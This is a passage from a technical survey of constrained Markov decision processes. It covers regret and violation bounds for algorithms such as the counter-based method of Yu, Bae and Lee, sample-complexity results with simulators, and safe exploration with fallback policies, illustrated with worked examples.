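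When limits are added, solutions of the linear programme no longer correspond one to one with stationary policies, which is the main obstacle. Atia and colleagues object that Kallenberg's method was intractable and did not guarantee a policy that met the limits. They restore the correspondence by considering only stationary policies under which the agent ends up in a terminal region, a connected part of the MDP that no action can leave. The agent may pass through transient states first.

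In the strictest version, which Atia and colleagues call edge-preserving, the policy keeps using every possible transition within a terminal region. Class-preserving policies can avoid some transitions as long as the region does not break up in ways that would spoil the correspondence. They often earn more because they can avoid low-reward transitions, and the gain was substantial in some experiments. For each type, Atia and colleagues prove that a linear programme gives the best policy of that type and that the policy meets its limits on long-run frequencies. Their experiments show that the programmes scale to large problems.

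The restriction excludes some useful behaviour. When the guard cannot return from site 2, only site 2 is a terminal region, so the restriction forces her to end up there instead of staying at site 1. When she can travel both ways, the two sites form one terminal region. An edge-preserving policy must then keep her moving between them, so coverage can approach 1/2 at each site but never reach it.

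## Learning an unknown system that is never reset

Every linear programme so far requires the transition probabilities. An agent that does not know them must estimate them as it works, and its mistakes count from the start. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gives an algorithm whose total losses grow about as slowly as possible with the length of the run. It handles one goal and one limit, both long-run averages, so it too covers only part of the full problem.

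### Regret and violation

Suppose the agent acts for $T$ steps, and let $J^*$ be the best average reward of any feasible stationary policy. With cost $c$ and limit $d$, the usual measures of learning are

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J^*-r(s_t,a_t)\big),\qquad \text{Violation}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(c(s_t,a_t)-d\big).$$

Each limit has its own violation. If regret and all the violations grow more slowly than $T$, their per-step averages tend to zero. The growth rate matters in practice. Ignoring constants, a total of $\sqrt T$ after a million steps averages 0.001 per step, $T^{2/3}$ averages 0.01, and $T^{3/4}$ averages about 0.03.

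An algorithm can get low regret by violating the constraints. The server that always runs fast finishes 2 jobs per step, while the best feasible policy finishes 1.5, so its regret is $-0.5T$. But it is hot half the time instead of a quarter, so its violation is $0.25T$. Singh and colleagues therefore treat the regret and all the violations as one vector. They prove that, for any algorithm, a weighted sum of the vector's entries must grow at least about as fast as $\sqrt T$.

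The violation is a signed sum, so a later shortfall can cancel an earlier excess, which is reasonable for an electricity budget but not for injuries. If the server runs fast for 1,000 steps, it is hot for about 500 of them, 250 more than the limit allows. If it then runs slowly for 1,000 steps, it is almost never hot, which puts it about 250 below the limit. Its total violation is then close to zero, although it was hot twice as often as permitted during the first 1,000 steps.

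### Why limits and missing resets make learning harder

In an episodic task, a bad decision can harm at most the rest of the episode. Without resets, the agent has to recover on its own from whatever state its mistakes lead to.

The span of the bias measures how much this matters. It is the largest difference in total future reward between starting in one state and starting in another. Under the policy of always running fast when cool, a server that starts cool finishes 2 more jobs in total than one that starts hot, so the span is 2. A larger span magnifies the effect of each estimation error. Here, if the agent overestimates the chance of staying cool by 0.1, it overrates running fast by $0.1\times2=0.2$ jobs.

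Algorithms for problems without constraints usually plan optimistically, choosing the model with the highest achievable reward among those that fit the data. The span stays bounded because an agent in a bad state can always travel to a good one and loses only what it could have earned on the way. Chen, Jain and Luo (2022), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints*, point out that this argument fails when there are constraints. A greedy policy takes the highest-valued action in every state, but a feasible policy may have to forgo that action even when it leads to a better state. According to Chen and colleagues, two 2021 papers by Agarwal and co-authors do not account for this problem, and their results appear to be wrong.

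Ordinary optimism can also break a limit permanently. In an example from Singh and colleagues, each step in state 2 gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and state 1 gives neither. From state 2, the agent returns to state 1 with probability 0.5. In state 1, one action leads to state 2 with probability 0.5 and the other with an unknown probability $\theta$. If $\theta=0.75$, the agent spends 0.5 of its time in state 2 with the first action and 0.6 with the second, so only the first meets a limit of 0.55 on average cost when used alone. UCRL2, a standard optimistic algorithm, correctly learns that the second action earns more and then uses it forever.

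Singh and colleagues have the agent choose a plausible model and a policy together, so that the policy meets every limit in that model. Older methods treated the current estimates as exact, so an estimation error could leave the agent with no feasible policy. On the invented road in the Arizona section, this would happen if the agent estimated the chance of wear at 0.22 instead of 0.20. Their method also avoids this problem as long as the set of plausible models contains the true one, because a feasible choice then exists.

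### A multiplier that moves

Another approach is to learn the multiplier. The primal-dual algorithm of Yu, Baek and Lee divides the run into episodes of $H$ steps. Nothing resets between episodes; the agent only makes a new plan. In episode $k$ it plans for the reward $r-\lambda_k c$. If the average cost in the episode exceeds the limit, the multiplier goes up, and if it is below the limit, the multiplier comes down:

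$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k+\eta\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{episode }k}\big(c(s_t,a_t)-d\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The algorithm keeps $\lambda$ between 0 and $2/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the Slater constant. This leaves room for the correct multiplier, which is at most $1/\delta$.

Two kinds of error pull the episode length in opposite directions. A plan for $H$ steps ignores where the agent will be afterwards, which can cost a fixed amount per episode, or about $T/H$ in total. Longer episodes reduce this loss. But the excess cost in one episode can be as large as $H$, so the multiplier can move by as much as $\eta H$ at once. The standard analysis bounds the loss from using wrong multipliers by

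$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta TH}{2}.$$

If $\eta$ is small, the multiplier takes too long to reach the right level, and if $\eta$ is large, it overshoots. With the best $\eta$, the errors from these two effects add up to $\lambda\sqrt{HT}$, which grows with the episode length $H$. The other error, $T/H$, shrinks as $H$ grows. Ignoring the factor $\lambda$, the two are equal at $H=T^{1/3}$, where both are $T^{2/3}$. For a million steps, this means 10,000 episodes of 100 steps.

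The difficulty is that the agent plans each episode as if the multiplier were constant and then changes it. Yu, Baek and Lee left open whether any efficient algorithm could reach $\sqrt T$ in weakly communicating models.

### A counter instead of a multiplier

Yu, Bae and Lee settle this for finite models by making the accumulated violation part of the state. The agent keeps a counter $z$ that starts at 0 and changes by

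$$z_{t+1}=z_t+c(s_t,a_t)-d,$$

rounded to a grid with spacing $1/\sqrt T$. The agent knows the cost function, so it can predict exactly how each action will change the counter. It still has to estimate only the original transition probabilities, and it can pool all its visits to a state-action pair, whatever the counter was at the time.

A function called the Huber potential turns the counter into bonuses and penalties:

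$$\Phi(z)=\begin{cases}0 & z\le 0,\\[2pt] \dfrac{\Lambda z^2}{2W} & 0<z\le W,\\[6pt] \Lambda\left(z-\dfrac W2\right) & z>W,\end{cases}\qquad \Lambda=\frac2\delta,\quad W=\sqrt T.$$

The agent then maximises the reshaped reward

$$\tilde r_t=r(s_t,a_t)+\Phi(z_t)-\Phi(z_{t+1}).$$

An action that raises a positive counter brings a penalty, and one that lowers it brings a bonus. The slope of $\Phi$ acts as the multiplier. For example, if $T=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.2$, then $\Lambda=10$ and $W=100$:

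| Accumulated violation | Slope of the potential | Penalty for exceeding the limit by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 2.5 | about 0.75 |
| 50 | 5 | about 1.5 |
| 100 or more | 10 | about 3 |

The penalty still depends on past violations, but the rule that sets it never changes. When planning, the agent can therefore account for how a violation now will increase the penalty for later ones.

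The bonuses and penalties also cancel along the way. Each $\Phi(z_{t+1})$ appears once with a minus sign and once, a step later, with a plus sign, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\tilde r_t=\sum_{t=1}^T r(s_t,a_t)-\Phi(z_{T+1}).$$

In the example, raising the counter from 0 to 50 adds 125 in penalties, and bringing it back to 0 gives 125 in bonuses, however many steps this takes. The total depends only on the final violation.

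The Huber potential becomes a straight line above $W$, so no step can carry a penalty much larger than $\Lambda$. Other potentials would telescope too, but the slope of a quadratic or exponential one grows without bound. After a long period of violation, single steps could carry enormous penalties, and small errors in the estimated probabilities would have very large effects. Sauté RL, an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues, also adds a safety budget to the state, but it makes the penalty infinite once the budget runs out because it is designed to meet the limit in almost every run.

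### Planning and clipping

The agent makes a new plan every $\sqrt T$ steps and carries its state and counter over to the next plan. It computes each plan backwards from the last step of the episode. The value of an action is its reshaped reward, plus the expected value of the next state under the estimated probabilities, plus an exploration bonus. The bonus is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ after $N$ visits to the state-action pair, so the agent is optimistic about actions it has seldom tried.

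Then, for each value of the counter, it finds the lowest value among the original states and clips the other states' values to at most $2C$ above it. The number $C$ depends on $\delta$ and on the spans of the best feasible policy but does not grow with $T$. Without clipping, the analysis would have to allow for differences of order $\sqrt T$ between states, so the exploration bonuses would have to be $\sqrt T$ times larger and the bound on regret would be no better than $T$. Clipping preserves the optimism because, for any fixed counter, the values of the best feasible policy never differ by more than $2C$.

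Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest value. Greedy planning works again because the agent can choose different actions in the same original state, depending on the counter. On the worn road, it could put off repairs while the counter is low and make them once it is high, instead of choosing at random whether to repair.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let $S$ and $A$ be the numbers of states and actions, and let $h_r$ and $h_c$ be the bias spans of the best feasible policy for reward and cost. Yu, Bae and Lee prove that in a weakly communicating MDP, with high probability,

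$$\text{Regret}(T)\le\tilde O\Big(\Big(h_r+\frac{1+h_c+h_c^2}{\delta}\Big)S^2A\sqrt T\Big),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The violation is also of order $\sqrt T$.

The proof first shows that, because of the optimism, the agent's regret in reshaped rewards is of order $\sqrt T$. The best feasible policy falls short of $J^*$ by at most $C$ per episode in reshaped rewards, so $\sqrt T$ episodes add at most $C\sqrt T$. Combining this with the telescoped sum gives, for some $B$ that grows at most logarithmically with $T$,

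$$\text{Regret}(T)+\Phi(z_{T+1})\le B\sqrt T.$$

The potential is never negative, so this already bounds the regret.

The violation needs strong duality. An agent can beat $J^*$ in the long run only by breaking the limit, and each unit of violation gains it at most $\lambda^*$, the correct multiplier. Regret is therefore at least $-\lambda^*z_{T+1}$, apart from an error of order $\sqrt T$. If the final counter $z$ is above $W$, putting this into the inequality gives

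$$\frac2\delta\Big(z-\frac W2\Big)\le\frac z\delta+B'\sqrt T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad z\le W+\delta B'\sqrt T,$$

where $B'$ also includes the new error. The maximum slope of $2/\delta$ is at least twice $\lambda^*$, so a large violation always costs more than it earns.

A larger width $W$ lets more violation build up before the full penalty applies, but if $W$ is much smaller than the episode length, the slope changes so much during an episode that $C$ is no longer bounded. Setting $W$ and the episode length to $\sqrt T$ avoids these problems.

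### Running time and prior knowledge

The algorithm is efficient in the theoretical sense, since it runs in polynomial time. The counter has about $4T^{3/2}$ possible values. For each of the $T$ steps, planning covers every combination of state, action and counter value and averages over $S$ next states, which takes on the order of $S^2AT^{5/2}$ operations in total. With 8 states, 2 actions and a million steps, that is about $10^{17}$ operations before constant factors, and doubling the number of steps multiplies the operations by 5.7.

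The agent must also know the reward and cost functions, the length of the run, the Slater constant and the two spans in advance. Assuming that it knows the spans is hard to justify, because they describe the best feasible policy, which the agent is trying to find.

The theorem also assumes that an optimal stationary policy exists and has the same averages from every starting state. Chen and colleagues cite a textbook theorem to show that such a policy exists, but the example of the guard with two sites shows that it may not exist when there is a limit.

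Extending the result to several limits would take much more computation, because each limit would need its own counter and the number of counter combinations would grow exponentially with the number of limits. Yu, Bae and Lee mention an episodic algorithm that tracks several budgets in this way, and the computation it needs is exponential in the number of constraints.

### Earlier rates

Chen and colleagues had already proved $\sqrt T$ bounds on regret and constraint violation in weakly communicating MDPs, but not for a computationally efficient algorithm. Their basic algorithm solves a linear programme for each episode. It allows the total cost in the episode to exceed the limit by the cost span, because even the best feasible policy may do so from a bad starting state. This gives $T^{2/3}$ bounds on both measures. To reach $\sqrt T$, they also require the planned values to have a small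 span. This makes the set of allowed plans non-convex, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve the resulting problem.

Chen and colleagues get a better result for ergodic MDPs, where their algorithm's constraint violation stays bounded by a constant as $T$ grows. The algorithm improves its policy gradually and aims slightly below the constraint limit.

Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2023) and Yu, Baek and Lee study linear models, in which known features of each state-action pair determine the rewards, costs and transition probabilities. Such models can have far more states than a table could hold. Bai, Mondal and Aggarwal (2024) adjust the parameters of a general class of policies. Their rate excludes the error that arises if the class contains no good policy, and that error can grow in proportion to $T$.

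| Algorithm | Type of MDP | Several limits? | Regret | Violation | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Unichain | Yes | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, policy optimisation | Ergodic | No | $\sqrt T$ | Constant | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, linear programme | Weakly communicating | No | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, span constraints | Weakly communicating | No | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | No |
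| Ghosh and colleagues | Ergodic, linear | – | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | Yes |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Weakly communicating, linear | – | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | No |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Weakly communicating, linear | – | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | Yes |
| Bai and colleagues | Ergodic | – | $T^{4/5}$ | $T^{4/5}$ | Yes |
| Yu, Baek and Lee | Weakly communicating, linear | No | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | Yes |
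| Yu, Bae and Lee | Weakly communicating | No | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | Yes |

The rates for Ghosh and for Bai come from Yu, Bae and Lee's comparison, which does not list the number of limits. The bounds of Singh and of Bai hold in expectation, and the others hold with high probability. Singh and colleagues' rate does not require the Slater condition. If the condition holds, they can also tighten the limits that matter most, but this increases regret and leads to larger violations of the other limits.

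In September 2026, Yu, Bae and Lee described their algorithm as the first efficient one with $\sqrt T$ bounds for finite, weakly communicating models. Provodin and colleagues had reached the same rate for communicating models in 2024, but their bound holds only on average over a prior distribution of models. For linear models, Yu, Bae and Lee expect the counter to give only a $T^{2/3}$ bound, because the agent would have to learn a separate set of values for every level the counter can reach.

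The new bound grows more slowly with $T$ than the bound for the linear-programme method of Chen and colleagues. However, it contains the factor $S^2A$, while theirs contains only the cube root of that factor. Ignoring the other factors, the new bound is smaller only when $T$ exceeds $(S^2A)^4$, which is about 270 million steps with 8 states and 2 actions.

### A test over 32,000 steps

Yu, Bae and Lee tested their algorithm on a model of that size. The agent moves along a chain of six states, with a small chance of jumping to the end at each step, and then starts again. One of its two actions counts towards a required average of at least 0.7. In the first three states, only the other action gives a reward, so the agent has to give up reward to satisfy the requirement. The policy with the highest reward averages only about 0.39, and the Slater constant is about 0.14.

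Each algorithm ran 10 times for 32,000 steps. The new algorithm's regret and violation both grew more slowly than the number of steps, and both were lower than those of the primal-dual algorithm of Yu, Baek and Lee. The efficient weakly communicating algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues broke the limit at a steady rate. The linear-programme method of Chen and colleagues did too, and so earned more than the best feasible policy. The fourth baseline chose its actions at random.

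Chen and colleagues' method violated the limit at a steady rate in this test, which is consistent with their theorem. Its episodes lasted only 7 steps, and each plan could exceed the limit by the cost span, so the excess was about the same in every episode. Longer runs use longer episodes, so the total violation by the end of a run grows only as $T^{2/3}$.

The test is weaker evidence for the new theorem than it may seem, because Yu, Bae and Lee ran the algorithm with a lower clipping level and a much smaller exploration bonus than the theorem requires. With the theorem's formulas, the bonus would have stayed above 30 for every action throughout the run, while the rewards are at most 1, so the agent would have done little but explore. Yu, Bae and Lee also computed the spans and the Slater constant from the true transition probabilities, which a real agent would not have.

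The size of the bonus matters in practice. In a further test with three runs per setting, each algorithm's bonus was multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 10. The new algorithm's regret and violation both grew slowly for every factor up to 1. Each baseline had steadily growing regret or violation for at least one factor.

### Learning from a simulator

An agent with a simulator can sample a next state from any state-action pair without first having to reach that state, and its mistakes harm nobody. The main question is then how many samples it needs to find a good policy. Wei, Li and Yang (2025) bound this number in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* for problems with one reward and one limited quantity, both measured as long-run averages. They require the policy's average reward to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and they compare the case where the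 policy may exceed the limit by up to $\varepsilon$ with the case where it may not exceed the limit at all.

Let $h$ bound the bias spans of all deterministic stationary policies, and let $\tau$ bound the expected time before such a policy settles into a recurrent class. Up to constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are

$$\frac{SA(h+\tau)}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ to meet the limit within }\varepsilon,\qquad \frac{SA(h+\tau)}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\ \text{ to meet it exactly.}$$

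Meeting the limit exactly takes about 100 times as many samples when the Slater constant is 0.1, and would take about 16,000 times as many when it is 0.008, as on the invented road.

The factor $1/\delta^2$ comes from the safety margin. The agent plans for a slightly stricter limit to be sure of meeting the real one. Tightening the limit by $x$ can reduce the reward by about $x/\delta$, since the multiplier is of order $1/\delta$. To lose no more than about $\varepsilon$ in reward, the agent must therefore keep the margin to at most about $\varepsilon\delta$. Its estimates have to be more accurate than the margin, and an accuracy of $\varepsilon\delta$ takes about $1/(\varepsilon\delta)^2$ samples. When small violations are acceptable, the agent plans for a slightly looser limit instead, which creates the slack it needs.

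Wei and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor $1/\delta^2$ when the limit must hold exactly. In weakly communicating MDPs, this holds even if the algorithm chooses its samples as it goes. The part of the lower bound that involves $\tau$ assumes equal numbers of samples from every state-action pair. Their upper bounds need an extra assumption about how much discounted totals vary, because the method replaces the average with a discounted sum whose discount factor is close to 1.

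The method is primal-dual. Changing the multiplier causes less trouble here because the agent collects all its samples first and then adjusts the multiplier on the estimated model, which takes computing time but no new data. The result is a random mixture of deterministic policies. The agent picks one at random at the start, so the limit holds only in expectation, as with the guard's coin toss.

For several limits, Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, give bounds for discounted sums, not long-run averages. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are rescaled to amounts per step, their bounds for $m$ limits are

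$$\frac{m\,SA}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ to meet the limits within }\varepsilon,\qquad \frac{m^3SA}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\ \text{ to meet them exactly.}$$

The Slater constant appears in the same way as for averages, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $h+\tau$. Because $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1, these formulas do not bound long-run averages.

Going from one limit to ten multiplies the first bound by 10 and the second by 1,000. The second bound's cubic growth probably comes more from the proof than from the difficulty of the problem. Buckley and colleagues account for every combination of multipliers on a grid, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with $m$. They note that an earlier method for meeting the limits exactly has a bound with only a factor of $m$, although that bound grows faster as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Another earlier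 method, which allows small violations, has a bound with only a factor of $\log m$, but it contains $S^2$ instead of $S$.

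## Learning several goals without breaking a limit

An agent that learns by trial and error usually breaks some limits, and the bounds in the previous section only restrict how much it breaks them. Li and colleagues give algorithms that, with high probability, keep every policy the agent uses within every limit, for any number of goals and limits. The algorithms are for episodic tasks, in which the system restarts after $H$ steps, so they do not solve the full problem with long-run averages.

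In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026), Li and colleagues require zero hard violation, which is a total that counts only the excesses. Unlike the signed violation in the previous section, their guarantee does not let the agent make up for an excess later.

Earlier algorithms learn a single goal without breaking a limit. According to *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025), they first run a policy known to be safe, then solve linear programmes that combine optimistic estimates of reward with pessimistic estimates of cost.

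### Falling back on a safe policy

The agent starts with a safe policy whose expected cost per episode, $b_j$, is known and below the limit $d_j$ for every constraint $j$. A self-driving car, for example, could start with a cautious rule-based controller.

The agent uses its data to estimate the rewards, costs and transition probabilities, each with a margin of error that shrinks as it gathers experience. It adds the margins to the estimated rewards as an exploration bonus. It then multiplies each entry of its current occupancy measure by a factor that grows with this optimistic reward. The result may break the limits or the balance equations, so the agent replaces it with the closest occupancy measure that is possible under some plausible model and meets the limits when costs are at their lowest plausible values.

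The policy recovered from this table is only a candidate. The agent now works out $u_j$, the highest cost that the candidate could plausibly have. If $u_j$ is above $d_j$ for some limit, it uses the safe policy for the whole episode with probability

$$\psi=\max_{j:\,u_j>d_j}\ \frac{u_j-d_j}{u_j-b_j},$$

and the candidate otherwise. For example, if the limit is 10, the safe policy costs 4 and the candidate could cost up to 16, then $\psi=6/12$. The expected cost is at most $0.5\times4+0.5\times16=10$.

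The agent uses low costs to choose the candidate and high costs to check it because it has to explore. If it ran only policies it already knew to be safe, it might never find out that better ones are safe too. Over $T$ episodes, the expected number of times it falls back on the safe policy grows only as $\sqrt T$.

Because of the random choice, "every policy is safe" means only that each policy meets the limit on average over that choice. In the example, the agent runs a candidate with an expected cost of up to 16 in half of such episodes. This may be acceptable for an energy budget but is harder to accept for collisions. Li and colleagues also cover limits on the cost at a single step, but these too hold only in expectation.

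At the end, the algorithm averages the occupancy measures of all the policies it has used and derives a single policy from the average. This policy meets the limits because each occupancy measure meets them and the limits are linear. However, the algorithm as written needs the true transition probabilities to compute these measures, and the agent does not know them. The agent can instead pick one of its $T$ past policies at random before each episode, which gives the same expected rewards and costs.

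### Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation

To choose between compromises, the user gives each goal $k$ a positive weight $w_k$, with weights that add up to 1. Let $V_k(\pi)$ be the expected total of reward $k$ in an episode and $V_k^*$ the most that any safe policy can achieve on that goal alone. The agent minimises

$$\sigma\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\!\left(\frac{w_k\,\big(V_k^*+\iota-V_k(\pi)\big)}{\sigma}\right),$$

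where $\sigma$ controls the smoothing and $\iota$ is a small positive constant that keeps every shortfall above zero. When $\sigma$ is close to zero, the formula is close to the largest weighted shortfall. Unlike a score based only on the worst goal, the smooth version never leaves room to improve the other goals for free, since every goal contributes to the sum.

The three-action example in the sensor section shows the difference from a weighted sum. Its safe Pareto front is the segment from (0.64, 0.28) to (0.28, 0.64). If each choice of action is a one-step episode and $\sigma=\iota=0.1$, the two methods choose these points:

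| Weight on goal 1 | Weighted sum | Smooth Tchebycheff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | (0.28, 0.64) | (0.36, 0.56) |
| 0.50 | Every point ties | (0.46, 0.46) |
| 0.55 | (0.64, 0.28) | (0.51, 0.41) |
| 0.60 | (0.64, 0.28) | (0.56, 0.36) |
| 0.70 | (0.64, 0.28) | (0.64, 0.28) |

Li and colleagues prove that positive weights reach every point on the safe front and no others. If a safe policy dominated the minimiser, it would make at least one exponential smaller and none larger, which is impossible. For the converse, take any point $v$ on the front. The safe values form a convex polytope, so $v$ maximises some weighted sum with positive coefficients $a_k$. It also minimises the smooth score if the slopes of the score are proportional to these coefficients, which means

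$$w_k\exp\!\left(\frac{w_k\,(V_k^*+\iota-v_k)}{\sigma}\right)=\beta a_k\quad\text{for every } k$$

for some $\beta>0$. The left side rises from zero without bound as $w_k$ grows, so each $\beta$ gives exactly one set of weights. Increasing $\beta$ increases all of them, and at one value they add up to 1.

All minimisers for a given set of weights also have the same value on every goal, so each set of weights gives a single compromise. Both proofs assume that policies may randomise, and they use the episodic setting only to show that the safe values form a convex polytope. Safe long-run averages in a unichain MDP also form a convex polytope, so smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation reaches the whole safe front there too.

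The agent does not know the values $V_k^*$ and has to learn them safely. It therefore trains one extra policy for each goal, with the same fallback, and runs the task $K+1$ times in each round of learning.

### How much experience the guarantee takes

Let $S$ and $A$ be the numbers of states and actions. After $T$ rounds, the score of the final policy is within about

$$(1+\phi H)\,H^2S^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{A}{T}},\qquad \phi=\max_j\left(\frac{H}{d_j-b_j}\right)^2,$$

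of the best safe score, ignoring constants, logarithms and terms that shrink as $1/T$. The number $\phi$ measures how little room the known safe policy leaves. If its slack is a tenth of the longest possible episode cost, $\phi$ is 100. Halving the slack makes $\phi$ four times as large, and the agent then needs about 16 times as many rounds for the same accuracy.

If only the final policy has to respect the limit, the sample bound grows more slowly as the slack shrinks. It quadruples when the slack halves, as with the simulator in the previous section, and doesn't depend on the slack if small violations are acceptable. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves this for one reward in episodic tasks. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) had found the same contrast for discounted sums in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*.

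The user may not know the weights in advance, or may want to try several. For this case, Li and colleagues separate exploration from planning. While exploring, the agent ignores the goals and is rewarded for visiting state-action pairs about which it knows little, with the same safe fallback. It can then compute a safe policy for any weights from the stored data. The error after $T$ exploration episodes and $N$ rounds of computation is about

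$$\phi H^4S^2\sqrt{\frac{A}{T}}+\frac{H}{\sqrt N}.$$

More computation reduces the second term without more interaction with the system. The first term is $H\sqrt S$ times as large as the main term in the bound for known weights, so the same accuracy takes about $H^2S$ times as many episodes, or 3,200 times as many with 20 steps and 8 states. An agent with two goals and known weights runs the task three times per round, so by these bounds, exploring once takes fewer episodes only if the user wants to try more than about 1,000 sets of weights. The true break-even point could be much lower, because both bounds may be loose. Li and colleagues report no experiments that would locate it.

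### When no safe policy is known

If the agent has a safe policy but doesn't know its costs, it can run that policy until it has measured the slack well enough. This breaks no limits but can take a long time. With three limits, a million episodes, a 5% chance of failure and a slack of a tenth of the maximum cost, the bound on this phase is about 15,000 episodes.

An agent that knows no safe policy has to search for one, and may break limits as it does. Li and colleagues set up a game between two learning algorithms. One puts more weight on the limits the agent is breaking most, and the other looks for a policy with a low weighted cost. The search stops when the accumulated slack on every limit is too large to be due to chance. The agent then uses a random choice among the policies tried so far as its safe policy.

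After the search, every policy is safe again, so the total violation stays bounded however long the agent runs. The bound can still be very large, because its main term allows for a search of about $H^4S^2A/\varrho^2$ episodes, where $\varrho$ is the largest slack that any policy can have on all limits at once. With 20 steps, 8 states, 2 actions and a slack of 2, this is about 5 million episodes, before constants and logarithms.

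### Balancing long-run averages

*Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning with Vectorial Feedback and Complex Objectives* (Cheung, 2019) studies an agent that receives several outcomes at each step and maximises a concave function of their long-run averages. The agent never resets, and the MDP is communicating, meaning that for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second.

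Cheung's main example resembles the guard with two sites, except that the agent has to pass through a middle state between them. The agent wants to spend half its time at each site. If it stays one step at each, it spends four of every six steps travelling, and each site gets only a sixth of the time. Cheung proves that, as with the guard, every stationary policy falls short of the best score by a constant amount. Tossing a coin once at the start does not help, because Cheung scores the averages of the actual run.

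The algorithm combines the outcomes into one reward by weighting each according to how much the score would gain from more of it. An outcome below its target gets a higher weight. The agent then plans optimistically for this reward. If it updated the weights at every step, it would travel constantly between the sites, since a single step at one is enough to make the other look better. Cheung therefore keeps the plan until the changes in the weights, added up over the steps since the last update, exceed a threshold $Q$.

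After $t$ steps, one more step changes an average by about $1/t$, so after $n$ steps of the same plan the accumulated change is about $n^2/(2t)$. This change reaches the threshold when $n$ is of order $\sqrt{Qt}$. The stays therefore lengthen at the same rate as those of the guard who stays one step longer each time, but the agent doesn't have to know the transition probabilities. The loss per step falls as $1/\sqrt T$.

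In one simulation, the agent moved around a star with a centre and 12 branches. Its goals were to avoid the centre and divide its time equally among the branches, but it could not fully meet both because it had to cross the centre to change branches. All 13 visit frequencies approached the best achievable values together.

Cheung's algorithm can include minimum levels for the outcomes as penalties rather than strict limits. A shortfall of $v$ incurs a penalty of $\frac{L}{2}v^2$. If each unit of shortfall adds $p$ to the reward, the shortfall that maximizes reward minus penalty is $p/L$, which shrinks as $L$ grows but never reaches zero.

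### A safety margin that shrinks

Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations*, impose strict limits on long-run averages. They maximise a concave function of one average reward while keeping a convex function of several average costs below a bound, and say the method extends to several such bounds. They assume an ergodic MDP and an agent that knows the rewards and costs.

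The agent plans with the most favourable plausible model, but for limits that are stricter than the real ones by a margin of

$$\epsilon_t=\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{t}}.$$

With $\kappa=1$, the margin is 0.03 after 10,000 steps and 0.004 after a million. Errors in the model and bad luck can raise the total cost above plan by an amount of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$. Aggarwal and colleagues show, in their simpler version with linear goals and limits, that the margins over $T$ steps add up to at least $\frac{\kappa}{4}\sqrt{T\ln T}$. If $\kappa$ is large enough, the margins cover this excess and the total violation is zero. If the margin shrank faster, the excess would eventually outgrow the total margin.

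The margin costs little reward. Let $\mu^*$ be the occupancy measure of the best feasible policy and $\mu_\delta$ that of a policy with slack $\delta$. The mixture

$$\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\delta}\Big)\mu^*+\frac{\epsilon}{\delta}\,\mu_\delta$$

meets the limit with room $\epsilon$ to spare. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it gives up at most $\epsilon/\delta$ of the average reward. Added up over the run, the loss is of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}/\delta$. Wei and colleagues, whose agent collects all its data before planning, can instead fix the margin at $\varepsilon\delta/32$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward they are willing to lose.

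When there is little slack, the stricter problem may have no solution at first. On the invented road in the Arizona section, where the slack is at most about 0.008, a margin with $\kappa=1$ takes about 170,000 periods to fall to that level. If the run's minimum length is known in advance, the agent can start with the smaller margin for that length.

"Zero violation" means that the total violation is zero at the end of a long run. Agarwal and colleagues note that the agent can still break limits early on and make up for it by staying further below them later. Their guarantee is therefore much weaker than that of Li and colleagues, which keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode.

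Agarwal and colleagues also had to repair their proof, and they thank Chen and colleagues for finding a mistake in an earlier version. Their regret bound now depends on $T_M$, the longest expected travel time between two states under any policy. The proof in Aggarwal and colleagues' monograph still assumes that no other plausible model would give the chosen policy a higher reward. This is doubtful because the agent also chooses the model to keep costs low, and a model with a higher reward might break the cost limit, so the bound may need a further argument.

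Aggarwal and colleagues tested the method on a queue with room for five customers. The agent chooses how fast to serve and how many customers to admit, and earns more when the queue is short. One limit caps the average service effort, and the other keeps the agent from turning away too many customers. The best average reward is 4.48 with these limits and 4.8 without them. Over 50 runs of 500,000 steps, the optimistic algorithm did badly at first because its margins of error were wide. A variant that plans with a randomly sampled plausible model quickly came close to the best reward without breaking either limit. Both algorithms used $\kappa=1$, but the theorem requires $\kappa$ to grow in proportion to $T_MS\sqrt A$, and $S\sqrt A$ alone is 24 here.

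### What changes without resets

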